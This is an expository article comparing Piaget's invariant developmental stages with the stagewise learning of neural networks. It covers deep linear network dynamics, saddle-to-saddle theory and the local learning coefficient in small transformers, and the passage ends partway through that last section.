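# Do neural networks pass through the same developmental stages in the same order?

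## What an invariant sequence is and how to test for one in a neural network

An invariant sequence is a series of stages that every learner passes through in the same order, at whatever speed. The idea comes from developmental psychology, mainly from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980), who divided the development of children's thinking into four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants know the world through what they perceive and do. In the preoperational stage, from about two to seven, children have words and mental images but misjudge quantities when appearances change. In the concrete-operational stage, from about seven, they reason logically about things they can see or handle. In the formal-operational stage, from about eleven, they extend that logic to hypotheses. Piaget held that children reach these stages at different ages but always in the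 same order, without skipping any.

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, also change qualitatively as they learn, and researchers often divide their training into stages. Piaget's question therefore applies to networks too, and it is much easier to test in them because, unlike a child's development, a network's training can be repeated. A researcher can train the same network fifty times, change one condition at a time and inspect its internals at any point.

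### How a network trains, and what can differ between runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, scales the move. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a run may repeat it for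 millions of steps.

The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the network at that moment. A researcher can load the copy later and test it a thousand times without changing it, whereas a child would learn from taking the same test that often.

A stage is a stretch of training in which a network's behaviour or internal structure is of one recognisable kind, and researchers have to decide what counts as recognisable. For a single skill, the usual marker is the emergence time, the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a chosen threshold. The choice of threshold can change the order in which skills emerge. For example, in a single run, skill A might jump early to 60% accuracy and then improve slowly, while skill B starts later but reaches 95% before A reaches 90%. Skill A would then emerge first with a threshold of 50% but second with a threshold of 90%.

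Training runs can differ in seed, architecture, size, task distribution and curriculum. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the starting weights and the order of the examples. The architecture is the network's layout, meaning how many layers it has, what each computes and how they connect. Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. A network's size is its number of weights, which can change while the layout stays the same. The task distribution is the mix of problems that supplies the training examples, so changing it changes what there is to learn. A curriculum is a deliberate, non-random ordering of the training examples, which a researcher can change while keeping the examples the same.

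Of these changes, varying only the random seed is the mildest test, because the runs still have the same architecture and training data. An order that holds across seeds may still break when the architecture or the data change.

In-context learning is the use of examples in the input to do a task. Unlike training, it doesn't change the model's weights. For example, if a language model is given three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, it will often supply the French. Those examples no longer have any effect once the model starts again with an empty input. But the model acquires the ability to learn in context through training, so this ability has an emergence time like any other skill.

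### Piaget's criterion and its four companions

Piaget wrote in 1960 that there must be "a constant order of succession" before anyone may speak of stages. In geometry, for example, he thought it of little importance that children in New Guinea might grasp Euclidean ideas, such as distance, much earlier or later than children in Geneva. It would count against him if children somewhere grasped Euclidean ideas before topological ones, such as whether one thing encloses another.

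The psychologist Charles Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, pointed out that this criterion needs careful wording. If the order of the stages is to be evidence that stages exist, researchers cannot begin by sorting children into stages. They have to predict that behaviours belonging to the first stage appear before those belonging to the second, and so on, and that nothing in the environment can alter that order. Similarly, if a researcher labels the early part of every network's training run "stage one" and the late part "stage two", the order will be constant because of the labelling, so it is not evidence that stages exist.

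Brainerd found four further criteria in Piaget's writings:

- Cognitive structure: each stage has its own set of underlying mental structures, which Piaget described in the language of algebra.
- Integration: each stage absorbs the one before it as a part of itself.
- Consolidation: each stage completes its own achievements and at the same time prepares those of the next.
- Equilibration: development moves through a series of balanced states, each more stable than the last.

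He did not think the five criteria gave five independent tests. Integration and consolidation, as far as anyone could test them, repeat the sequence criterion's prediction that some behaviours come before others. He took the structures to be mostly descriptions of the tasks. Only equilibration impressed him, because on his reading it predicts bursts of learning separated by quiet periods, and a burst in which many skills arrive together suggests a common cause. In the article he judged that children's concepts develop too gradually to fit that prediction. In his reply to critics, in the same issue of the journal, he was less sure, because nobody had yet fitted a model of abrupt learning and a model of gradual learning to the same data.

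The sequence criterion depends on the order in which a network learns, not on how abruptly it learns. A network that improved smoothly would meet the criterion if the order were always the same, while one that learned in sudden jumps would fail it if the jumps came in a different order each time it was trained.

### What the studies of children found

The most direct way to test an order is to follow the same children for years. Such longitudinal studies are slow and expensive, so most researchers have instead tested children of different ages once each. In a commentary on Brainerd's article, the developmental psychologist Kurt Fischer complained that researchers usually analyze such data by comparing the average ages at which children pass each task, which is not an adequate test of a sequence. An average can hide children who learned the skills in the opposite order. A scalogram makes better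 use of the same data because it shows each child's results. If skill A always comes before skill B, some children will pass neither test, some will pass only A and some will pass both, but no child will pass only B.

In 1978 the anthropologist Sue Taylor Parker called the evidence from different cultures inadequate and inconsistent, though she cited two studies in which the sequence matched Piaget's prediction. One, unpublished at the time, covered 10,000 North American children from a range of cultures, and the other was a smaller study in Tanzania.

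Another approach was to compare children who develop at very different speeds. *Cognitive Development in Retarded and Nonretarded Persons* (Weisz and Zigler, 1979) reviewed 3 longitudinal and 28 cross-sectional studies of people with intellectual disabilities, then called "retarded". Many of the studies had a comparison group without disabilities. The hypothesis was that people with and without these disabilities go through the same stages in the same order and differ only in how fast and how far they progress. Five of the 31 studies contained a finding against it, and in four of them the finding was minor.

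Much of this work concerned conservation, the understanding that an amount stays the same when its shape changes. Piaget's colleague Bärbel Inhelder tested 159 people of widely varying ages and diagnoses on conservation of substance, weight and volume. Everyone who understood conservation of weight also understood it for substance, and everyone who understood it for volume also understood it for the other two. Another study that Weisz and Zigler reviewed tested 115 British pupils on six kinds of conservation, and all but 6 pupils fitted a single order.

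The one troublesome longitudinal study tested 49 young children with intellectual disabilities every month for a year or more, following them through the steps by which infants come to understand that a hidden object still exists. Ten of the children moved up and down the sequence, by as many as three or four steps, and most of those ten had abnormal brain-wave recordings or a history of seizures. Some children also appeared to skip steps. Weisz and Zigler were cautious about both results. A child who cannot attend to a hidden object for long will do badly on the test even if they understand that it still exists, and a child may pass through a step between two monthly visits.

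Another result in the same review seems to me a bigger problem for Piaget than the exceptions, though it did not count against the hypothesis under review.

In 1969 the psychologist Thomas Achenbach used optical illusions to test conservation of length, area and volume, in tasks designed to need no counting, adding or complicated explanations. Children in both groups did about equally well on all three, without the usual staggered order. Weisz and Zigler concluded that some of the orders in the other studies may come from the demands of particular tasks.

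### Orders that could not have been otherwise

Brainerd's main objection was that many of these orders could not have come out any other way, so it would hold even if every study had found the predicted order. He called such orders measurement sequences, in which each later item consists of the one before it plus something new. If B includes A, a child may have neither, A alone, or both, but not B alone. A researcher who seemed to find a child with B alone would conclude that one of the tests was faulty.

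One of Brainerd's examples is Piaget's account of number. At the first stage, a child cannot match the objects in one row one to one with the objects in another. At the second, the child can match them but no longer thinks the rows are equal in number when someone spreads one out. At the third, the child still knows they are equal after one is spread out. Brainerd argued that nobody can remember a match without being able to make it, so finding this order in every culture would confirm the order but show nothing about how minds develop. He did not claim that all of Piaget's sequences are like this, and he agreed that researchers still need to explain why children acquire the skills at all.

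The journal printed more than twenty commentaries with the article, and several pointed out a weakness in its argument. Brainerd had given addition and multiplication as a classic example of a measurement sequence, since multiplication is repeated addition. Joseph Scandura replied that a child can find 3 × 2 without adding, by laying out a grid of three columns and two rows and counting the cells. Thomas Berndt noted that a child might memorise the multiplication tables. One method can include another, but the task does not determine which method the learner uses. So calling an order a measurement sequence assumes something about how the learner does the task, and that assumption may be false.

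Another of Brainerd's examples is that children come to conserve substance before weight. Ellen Markman described a coherent world in which weight comes first, because children can check their beliefs about weight on a balance but have no such check for substance. She acknowledged that children do not develop in that order, but it took observation to establish this. John Flavell suspected that in some surroundings the order could have been reversed, and that someone would then have found a proof that the reversed order was necessary.

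Fischer's experiments also suggest that a developmental order can fail even when it seems inevitable. In one, preschool children managed a pretend story with three independent dolls before they managed one with two. In another, a task developed at virtually the same time as the simpler task it included.

Two further replies concern timing. Berndt observed that even where B contains A, a learner might acquire both at once, so there would be no stage with A alone. Albert Yonas and Lawrence Carleton added that a child moving forward on many different tasks at the same age would be good evidence of a common underlying change, even if logic fixed the order within each task.

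Brainerd's point holds when any method of passing the later test also involves passing the earlier one, not merely when the later task looks more complicated. Even the number example is open to doubt, because a child who watches an adult lay out two matching rows might know that the rows stay equal without being able to lay them out.

### Definition, data and learning

Suppose a network learns to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and a researcher records when it first reaches 90% accuracy on the last digit of the sum, on the first digit, and on the whole sum. The network can't reach the whole-sum milestone before the last-digit one, because every correct sum has a correct last digit. A thousand seeds would show the same order because of how the milestones are defined.

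The first and last digits have no such connection. A network that estimates roughly could get the first digit right and the last one wrong, while a network that handles only the units column would do the opposite. If every run still learned the last digit first, that would be a finding with two possible explanations.

A fixed order of stages could come from the data. Suppose a network is learning addition and the second number in most training examples is very small, as in 412 + 3. The network could nearly always copy the first digit of the sum from the first number, and would probably learn to do so early. Other examples might lead it to learn the last digit first. The order could also come from the way networks learn, because gradient descent from random starting weights may reach some solutions sooner than others on almost any mix of examples. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher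 can change the data while keeping the network and training method the same, then change the network or method while keeping the data the same. Often both will matter.

Weisz and Zigler report that Lawrence Kohlberg, who extended Piaget's approach to moral reasoning, attributed the constant order of the stages to the logic of the concepts, universal features of the nervous system and universal features of the environment. The last two are hard to separate in children, because all children grow up among solid objects that continue to exist out of sight, and no experimenter can raise a group of them anywhere else. With a neural network, an experimenter can change the whole environment by changing the training data.

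Only orders that come from the data or from the way networks learn are findings about development, and the two kinds do not support Piaget equally. An order that reverses when the data change may be interesting and reliable, but it fails his criterion because a change of environment altered it.

### The possible outcomes

Suppose a first run goes through four stages, A, B, C and D. A strict stage claim is that every other run will go through exactly these four stages in this order. A weaker claim specifies only a partial order, which sets the order of some pairs of stages but not others. For example, A might always come first and D last, while B and C can come in either order.

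| Outcome in a later run | Example | Strict claim | Partial order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order at another pace | A, B, C, D in half the steps | Holds | Holds |
| Skipped stage | A, B, D | Fails | Holds, but C is not necessary for D |
| Added stage | A, B, X, C, D | Fails | Holds |
| Order reversal | A, C, B, D | Fails | Holds only if it leaves B and C free |
| Return to an earlier state | A, B, A, C, D | Fails | Holds if it concerns first appearances only |

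Networks can go through an invariant sequence at different speeds, as Piaget expected of children. A skipped stage is more serious, because it shows that the network can reach the later stages without it, so it was not a necessary preparation for them. But a stage that seems to be skipped may only have been missed. If a stage lasts 200 steps and the program saves a checkpoint every 1,000, the stage can fall between checkpoints, just as a child's step can fall between two monthly visits. An added stage is equivalent to a skipped one, since the shorter run would seem to skip a stage if the longer run had come first.

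A reversal is the strongest evidence against an invariant sequence, because it shows that neither stage needs the other to come first. The partial order can still be right about the remaining pairs. But if researchers drop a pair from the claim after every reversal, no result can prove them wrong, and eventually they will be claiming nothing. A partial order is worth testing only if they state it before the new runs. The claim is stronger the more pairs it fixes, up to six for four stages.

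Whether a return to an earlier state counts against an invariant sequence depends on what is meant by a stage. Under Piaget's integration criterion, each stage absorbs the one before it, so the theory rules out falling back. Falling back is irrelevant if the claim is only about the order in which behaviours first appear. The ten children who went up and down in the longitudinal study would therefore count against the first version of the claim, but not necessarily against the second.

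### How to measure agreement

With four stages a researcher can simply look at the orders. With dozens of skills some summary is necessary, and the usual one is a rank correlation, a score from −1 to 1 for how well two orderings of the same items agree. A score of 1 means identical orders, −1 means exactly opposite ones, and unrelated orders score around 0. Spearman's version, where there are no ties, is

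ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two orders. Take A, B, C, D against A, C, B, D. B and C have each moved by one place, so Σd² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If A and D trade places instead, each moves by three, Σd² is 18, and ρ is −0.8.

Kendall's version counts the pairs that are in the same order in both lists, subtracts the number in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. For the swap of B and C, five pairs agree and one disagrees, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

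Two runs can have a high rank correlation and still learn many pairs of skills in opposite orders. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs, and two runs with a Kendall correlation of 0.9 would disagree about roughly 250 of them, which is close agreement but clearly violates the strict claim. In one of the longitudinal studies, Weisz and Zigler calculated a Spearman correlation of 0.634 between the order of difficulty of 29 tasks for children with intellectual disabilities and the order for children without. The two orders had much in common but were clearly not the same.

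The accuracy curves of any two skills that improve during training will correlate strongly, but this doesn't show which skill comes first or whether the two are related. Fischer, for example, reported a correlation of 0.88 between progress in classification skills and shoe size in children from two to seven, since both grow with age. The useful comparison is between the orders of the items in different runs.

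Counting violations tests the strict claim more directly. The researcher states an order and counts the learners, or the pairs of skills, that break it. The British study of six kinds of conservation had 6 violations among 115 pupils, or about 5%. Taken literally, a strict claim allows no violations, but a few may be measurement errors.

The mistakes can also create an order where there is none. In his reply to the commentators Brainerd wrote the share of learners who pass a test as

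p + (1 − p)f − pm,

where p is the share who really have the skill, f is the rate at which learners without it pass anyway, and m is the rate at which learners with it fail. Suppose half of a group has skill A and half has skill B. If the test for A is lenient, with f at 20% and m at 5%, then 57.5% will pass it. If the test for B is harsh, with the two rates the other way round, 42.5% will pass. A seems to come first, although the two skills are equally common. Brainerd concluded that data of this kind could neither confirm nor refute an invariant sequence, because he saw no way to estimate the two error rates separately.

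When testing a neural network, researchers can reduce measurement error by calculating how often guessing would succeed on a multiple-choice test, asking the same question in many formats, and sometimes looking for the relevant structure inside the network. Adding more questions is easy and reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a test that is systematically too hard or too easy. An order that depends on one threshold or one question format may therefore be an artifact of the test.

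Runs could still match by luck. Four stages can occur in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If all 24 were equally likely, one further run would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the first, and four further runs would have a 1 in 24⁴ chance of all matching it, which is 1 in 331,776. The weaker claim that A comes first and D last allows 2 of the 24 orders. If someone stated it in advance, four runs would have a 1 in 12⁴ chance of all satisfying it by luck, which is 1 in 20,736. Five runs in all are therefore enough to reject the idea that every order is equally likely.

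A handful of training runs with different random seeds is not enough to show that every run takes the same route. If one run in five took another route, five runs would all follow the common one about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. Fifty runs would all follow it only about once in 70,000 attempts. A handful can show what usually happens, but it takes many more runs to make it unlikely that a rare exception was missed.

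Running more seeds can't reveal a measurement sequence. If each of the four stages contains the one before it by definition, every run will show the same order, yet the calculation will still give a 1 in 331,776 chance of five runs agreeing if their orders were random. The remedy, following Scandura's grid, is to look for a learner that passes the later test and fails the earlier one, or to try to build one. For the adding network, one could train a copy on first digits alone and see whether it has to learn the last digits too. But no copy could get whole sums right and last digits wrong, because a whole sum includes its last digit.

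## Deep linear networks: a case where the order can be calculated

A deep linear network is about the simplest network that learns in stages, and its mathematics is easy enough that we can work out the order of the stages on paper. The calculation shows how much the order depends on each of the data, the starting weights and the way the network learns.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights. Most networks then apply a nonlinear function to the result before the next layer, commonly ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. A deep linear network leaves out this step. With two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Multiplying by two tables in a row is the same as multiplying once by their product, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. But it changes how the network learns, because gradient descent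 adjusts the two tables separately, and the effect of changing one depends on how large the other's weights currently are.

### Splitting the data into patterns

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used a deep linear network to model how children learn about living things. Given the name of an item, such as a canary, the network has to output the item's properties. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the learning rate is low, the training data affect learning only through a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to a contrast between properties, and has a strength s, its singular value.

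Here is a small variant of their example. A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose have three properties each. All four grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The decomposition gives four patterns:

- what all four items have in common, with strength √7, or about 2.65
- animals against plants, with strength √3, or about 1.73
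- canary against salmon, with strength 1
- oak against rose, with strength 1

The broader distinctions are stronger because more items and properties line up with them.

### How long each pattern takes

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already found a formula for how each pattern grows during training. In the simplest case a pattern has one weight u leading into the middle layer and one weight v leading out of it. Their product, a = uv, is the strength with which the network currently represents the pattern, and training has to bring it from almost nothing up to s. Gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

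τ du/dt = v(s − uv) and τ dv/dt = u(s − uv),

where t is training time and τ is a constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so two tiny weights grow very slowly at first. If they start equal they stay equal, and the product then follows τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). The solution is

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the value of a at the start. The curve is S-shaped: it stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s.

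To find when a pattern is half learned, set a(t) equal to s/2. This gives 2·exp(2st/τ) = exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀, so exp(2st/τ) = s/a₀ − 1, and therefore

t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1).

The strength s divides the whole expression, while the starting value a₀ appears only inside a logarithm. Tripling the strength therefore cuts the time to well under half, but tripling a small starting value barely shortens it.

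If two patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the strong one is half learned at (τ/6)·ln 2999, or about 1.33τ, and the weak one at (τ/2)·ln 999, or about 3.45τ. The two rises barely overlap, since the strong pattern is 90% learned by 1.70τ and the weak one doesn't reach 10% until 2.35τ.

In between, the network can tell animals from plants but not yet a canary from a salmon, and it makes a characteristic kind of mistake. Saxe and colleagues found that its prediction that a salmon can fly strengthens during this period and later weakens. They compared this with false beliefs that children hold without having been taught them, such as that worms have bones.

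A network with a single layer of weights, trained on the same data starting from zero, has half learned every pattern at τ·ln 2, or 0.69τ, whatever the pattern's strength. So the stages need both unequal strengths in the data and a second layer. If the threshold were fixed at 0.5 instead of half of each pattern's strength, the single-layer network would pass it at 0.18τ for the strong pattern and 0.69τ for the weak one, and would seem to learn them in order.

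### What changes the order and what does not

A new random seed changes the starting values. The table shows how the two patterns develop when the weak one starts with a larger value than the strong one.

| Start of the strong pattern (s = 3) | Start of the weak pattern (s = 1) | Strong half learned | Weak half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.33τ | 3.45τ |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.33τ | 2.30τ |
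| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.33τ | 0.69τ |

A tenfold head start isn't enough for the weak pattern to be learned at the same time as the strong one. For that, it has to start at about 0.065, or 65 times the strong one's value. If the strong pattern starts at one millionth, the weak one has to start nearly 7,000 times higher. Small random starting values rarely differ that much, so nearly every seed gives the same order. The order reverses when the starting values are large and uneven, as in the last row. This reversal also shows that the network can have either pattern without the other, so this is not one of Brainerd's measurement sequences.

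The order is much less certain when two patterns have similar strengths. For strengths of 1.1 and 1, a 1.7-fold head start for the weaker pattern is enough to reverse the order, and different seeds could easily produce that. In the example with the four living things, the last two patterns are equally strong, so the seed alone decides whether the network first separates the canary from the salmon or the oak from the rose. The formula therefore predicts a partial order from the data, before any training.

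Changing the data can change the strengths of the distinctions, and so the order in which the network learns them. In most family trees of items, the broadest distinctions are the strongest, so the network learns "animal" before "bird" and "bird" before "robin". But Saxe and colleagues constructed data in which the middle-level categories differ especially sharply from one another. Those distinctions then have the largest singular values, so the network learns them sooner. Another dataset favours the finest distinctions. Because the order depends on the data, it fails Piaget's criterion, even if it repeats reliably across seeds.

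### What the solution assumes

The formula assumes that the loss is the squared error and that the learning rate is so small that training is practically continuous. It also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. At the start, each pattern must have its own direction in the middle layer, so that the patterns do not interfere, and each pattern's incoming and outgoing weights must be equal. The middle layer also needs at least as many neurons as there are patterns, because a narrower network learns only the strongest ones.

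Random starting weights break the assumption that patterns do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues therefore ran simulations with 32 items from a five-level family tree, using 100 random starts. The formula was still a good approximation, although interference delayed learning somewhat. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network that used the S-shaped tanh function between layers, but they warned that this match probably depends on the task.

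Additional layers make the starting weights more important. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each input feature has its own chain of weights. The time a feature takes to emerge is a distance, which depends on its starting weights, divided by a speed, which is its correlation with the remaining error. In standard networks with two weights per chain, differences in distance stop mattering as the starting weights shrink towards zero, but with three or more weights they matter however small the weights are. If all three weights in a chain start equal, the time is inversely proportional to their size, so a feature with a third of another's correlation emerges at the same time if its weights start three times as large. Shrinking all the starting weights together does not restore the order set by the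 data, so different seeds can give different orders in these deeper networks.

The starting weights can also change which features the network ends up using. Zhao and colleagues describe a case with two training examples and four features, where many solutions fit the data perfectly. The network ordinarily settles on the third and fourth features, but if the first feature has only half the usual distance to travel, the network settles on the first and fourth.

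### From saddle to saddle

Before each pattern grows, the weights of a deep linear network are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as the ground does at a mountain pass. At one saddle point every weight is zero, and at another the strongest pattern is fully learned while the rest are still at zero. Training slows down near each saddle point, which produces a plateau in the loss, and speeds up again on the way to the next.

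Many kinds of network learn simple functions before complicated ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) argue in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that movement between saddle points can explain it. They measure simplicity by the number of units a network effectively uses. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides over the input) in a convolutional network, or a head in a transformer's attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input.

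Two theorems cover all three kinds of layer. The first is that for every point where a narrow network could come to rest, a wider network has a resting point that computes the same function. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero to the narrow network often produces such a point. The second is that training preserves certain relations between units. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical, and in many architectures a unit whose weights are all zero stays that way. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time.

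These theorems show that there is a sequence of solutions that use one unit, then two, and so on, but they don't show that training moves through them in that order. Zhang and colleagues analysed two-layer networks that start from small weights and found two different mechanisms by which this can happen.

In linear networks, the strongest pattern grows fastest. If the weights start at around ε, then when the strongest pattern reaches full size, the next is still at around ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two patterns. With strengths of 3 and 1 and an ε of 0.001, the second pattern is only at around 0.01, so the network has in effect learned just the first. Each later solution keeps the earlier patterns and adds to them, much as Piaget's integration criterion requires.

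The other mechanism operates in networks where each unit's response depends on the square of its weights, or on a product of two of them. These include linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers. In these networks, the unit that starts largest grows first. In the simplest version, a unit's size v follows dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, then when the first reaches 1, the second has only reached about 0.002. The random seed therefore strongly influences which attention head grows first.

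Two training runs could use their attention heads in different orders and still learn the same things in the same order. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates an earlier result about linear attention with separate key and query weights, which together determine how strongly a head responds to each part of the input. Such a network learns the main directions of variation in its inputs one at a time, from the largest to the smallest.

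Simplicity bias alone only partly explains the order of stages. It explains how many units the network uses at each stage, but not what those units do. Two runs could both go from one head to two to three while learning different things at each stage. In linear networks the singular values provide this information, but nobody has an equally complete formula for most other networks.

| Network | What increases between stages | What separates the stages in time | Support from Zhang and colleagues |
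|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Number of patterns | Different strengths in the data | Analysis of growth from small weights |
| Linear attention | Number of heads | Different starting weights | Analysis of growth from small weights |
| ReLU | Number of kinks in the function | Probably correlations in the data | Conjecture and simulations |
| Tanh | No general rule | No general rule | Analysis of the first phase only |

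Even the first two rows have not been proved for the whole of training. Zhang and colleagues note that such a proof exists only for networks whose weights form separate chains and start vanishingly small. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, along the best escape route from the first saddle point, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. In the sixteenth layer that is a factor of two, so a single pattern dominates there, though not overwhelmingly.

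The steps also appear with real images. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks, each with 1,000 neurons in the middle layer, to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The loss fell in two abrupt drops, each as one more singular value of the weights grew. The plateau between the drops was longer for 3 and 5, which look alike, than for 0 and 1. In the linear case, the singular value that governs this plateau was 1.38 for the first pair and 3.90 for the second.

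Two other theories derive an order from small starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) approximates training as two alternating steps, activating the dormant neuron that would help most and then adjusting the active ones. It predicts the order in which networks acquire the frequencies they use for modular arithmetic. In *Context Staircase* (2026), the small weights are those of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words. Higher-order signals contain more factors of these weights. If the weights are around 0.01, each order starts about a hundred times weaker than the one below, so the lowest dominates first. This advantage shrinks as the weights grow.

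### When the steps weaken or disappear

According to Zhang and colleagues, stepwise learning needs two conditions. The network must start close to a state in which it effectively uses fewer units than the task requires, and when it leaves a saddle point, it must follow a route along which it effectively uses only one or a few more units.

Large random starting weights break the first condition. As the weights get larger, the plateaus shorten and the loss curve becomes smooth. At intermediate sizes, the network still learns roughly from simple to complex, but without clear stages. However, Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large weights that contained only a few patterns, and these networks still showed plateaus later in training.

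When the singular values are equal, a linear network has no intermediate stages. It stays at the first saddle point, then learns all the patterns together. Linear attention still has plateaus when the corresponding values are equal, because its heads start from different weights. Adding heads shortens these plateaus, since the largest starting weights then lie closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network has little effect once there are enough for all the patterns.

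Some architectures have no intermediate stages. A linear network with only one output has none because a single unit can solve the task. Linear attention that merges the key and query weights into one table also has none, so its loss falls in one sharp drop, while the version with separate tables has several. Tanh networks break the second condition. They behave like linear networks while their weights are tiny, but as the weights grow, the training path need not lead to a saddle point with one effective unit.

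### The same data with a different training rule

These results are all for ordinary gradient descent. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examined Muon, a newer training rule that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon rescales each update to a table of weights so that the update is equally large in every direction it contains. In a simplified version, the weights u and v for every pattern grow at the same constant rate, so their product grows with the square of time and reaches the pattern's strength, s, after a time proportional to √s. A pattern of strength 3 therefore takes 1.73 times as long as one of strength 1, and the weaker pattern finishes first, which reverses the order found under gradient descent with the same data and starting weights.

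In linear attention, all the heads grow together under the simplified Muon, but those that learn the directions with more variance still finish first, so this reversal does not occur. Their advantage is small, because a direction needs eight times the variance to be learned in half the time.

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with one bright pixel added to each image. The pixel's position also indicated the correct digit, so the network could use either clue. With ordinary gradient descent on small random batches, the network relied on the digit's shape for a long time before it began to use the pixel. With the full version of Muon, it began to use the pixel earlier. At the end of training, when the two clues conflicted, the network trained with gradient descent mostly followed the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed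 the pixel. Ordinary gradient descent lost its advantage when the pixel was made brighter, because it then favoured the pixel as the stronger clue.

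## Two small transformers trained from five seeds each

Transformers have no formula like the one for deep linear networks, so researchers have to measure them as they train, and can easily miss a stage if they don't know what to look for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages without deciding in advance what the network would learn in each. They estimated the network's complexity at many checkpoints and divided the run wherever the complexity levelled off. They then looked for changes in behaviour or internal structure that could show what happened in each stage. They did this for two small transformers, training each from five seeds to see whether the same divisions recurred.

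### The two models and their tasks

The language model has two attention layers with eight heads each, and about 3.36 million weights. It lacks the feed-forward layers that most transformers have after each attention layer. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of only 5,000. It was trained for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens.

The other model has 51,717 weights, in two layers with four heads each, and does have feed-forward layers. It learns to do linear regression in context. A task is a list t of four hidden numbers. For each task the training program draws eight inputs x₁ to x₈, each a list of four numbers, and calculates an answer to each:

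t ~ N(0, I₄), x_k ~ N(0, I₄), y_k = t·x_k + noise.

All the hidden numbers and inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.125. If t is (2, −1, 0, 1), for example, the input (1, 1, 5, 0) has an answer near 1. The transformer receives x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and predicts each answer from its input and the earlier pairs. The loss is the average squared error,

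L = (1/8) Σ (ŷ_k − y_k)²,

where ŷ_k is the prediction. Every sequence has a new task, so the model can't store t in its weights and has to work it out from the examples.

A model that doesn't use the examples does best by always predicting zero, because the tasks average to zero. Its expected squared error is 4 + 0.125 = 4.125. Ridge regression makes the best use of the examples. It estimates t as (XᵀX + 0.125·I₄)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the earlier inputs and y lists their answers. For the first input, ridge regression also predicts zero, since there are no examples yet.

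### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Take a set of weights w* at a local minimum of the loss. The nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher fill a certain volume V(ε), which shrinks as ε does. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c and m depend on the shape of the loss around w*, and the exponent λ is the LLC.

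With a single weight and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so the LLC, λ, is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴ the range is ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. Adding the contributions of each weight gives an LLC of 3/2 for the loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃² and 1 for w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴. In the simplest cases the LLC is half the number of weights that affect the loss. A low value means that the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss, which mathematicians call degeneracy.

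The LLC doesn't depend on how steep the sides are. For example, 100w² has the same LLC as w². The LLC therefore gives different information from the usual measures of curvature, which missed three of the four stage boundaries in the regression model.

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a real network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint w*, they took small gradient steps with random noise added and a pull back towards w*. This procedure draws weights w with a probability roughly proportional to

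exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss and γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average L(w) − L(w*)).

If the loss is quadratic in d weights and there is no pull, each weight raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is d/2, the correct value.

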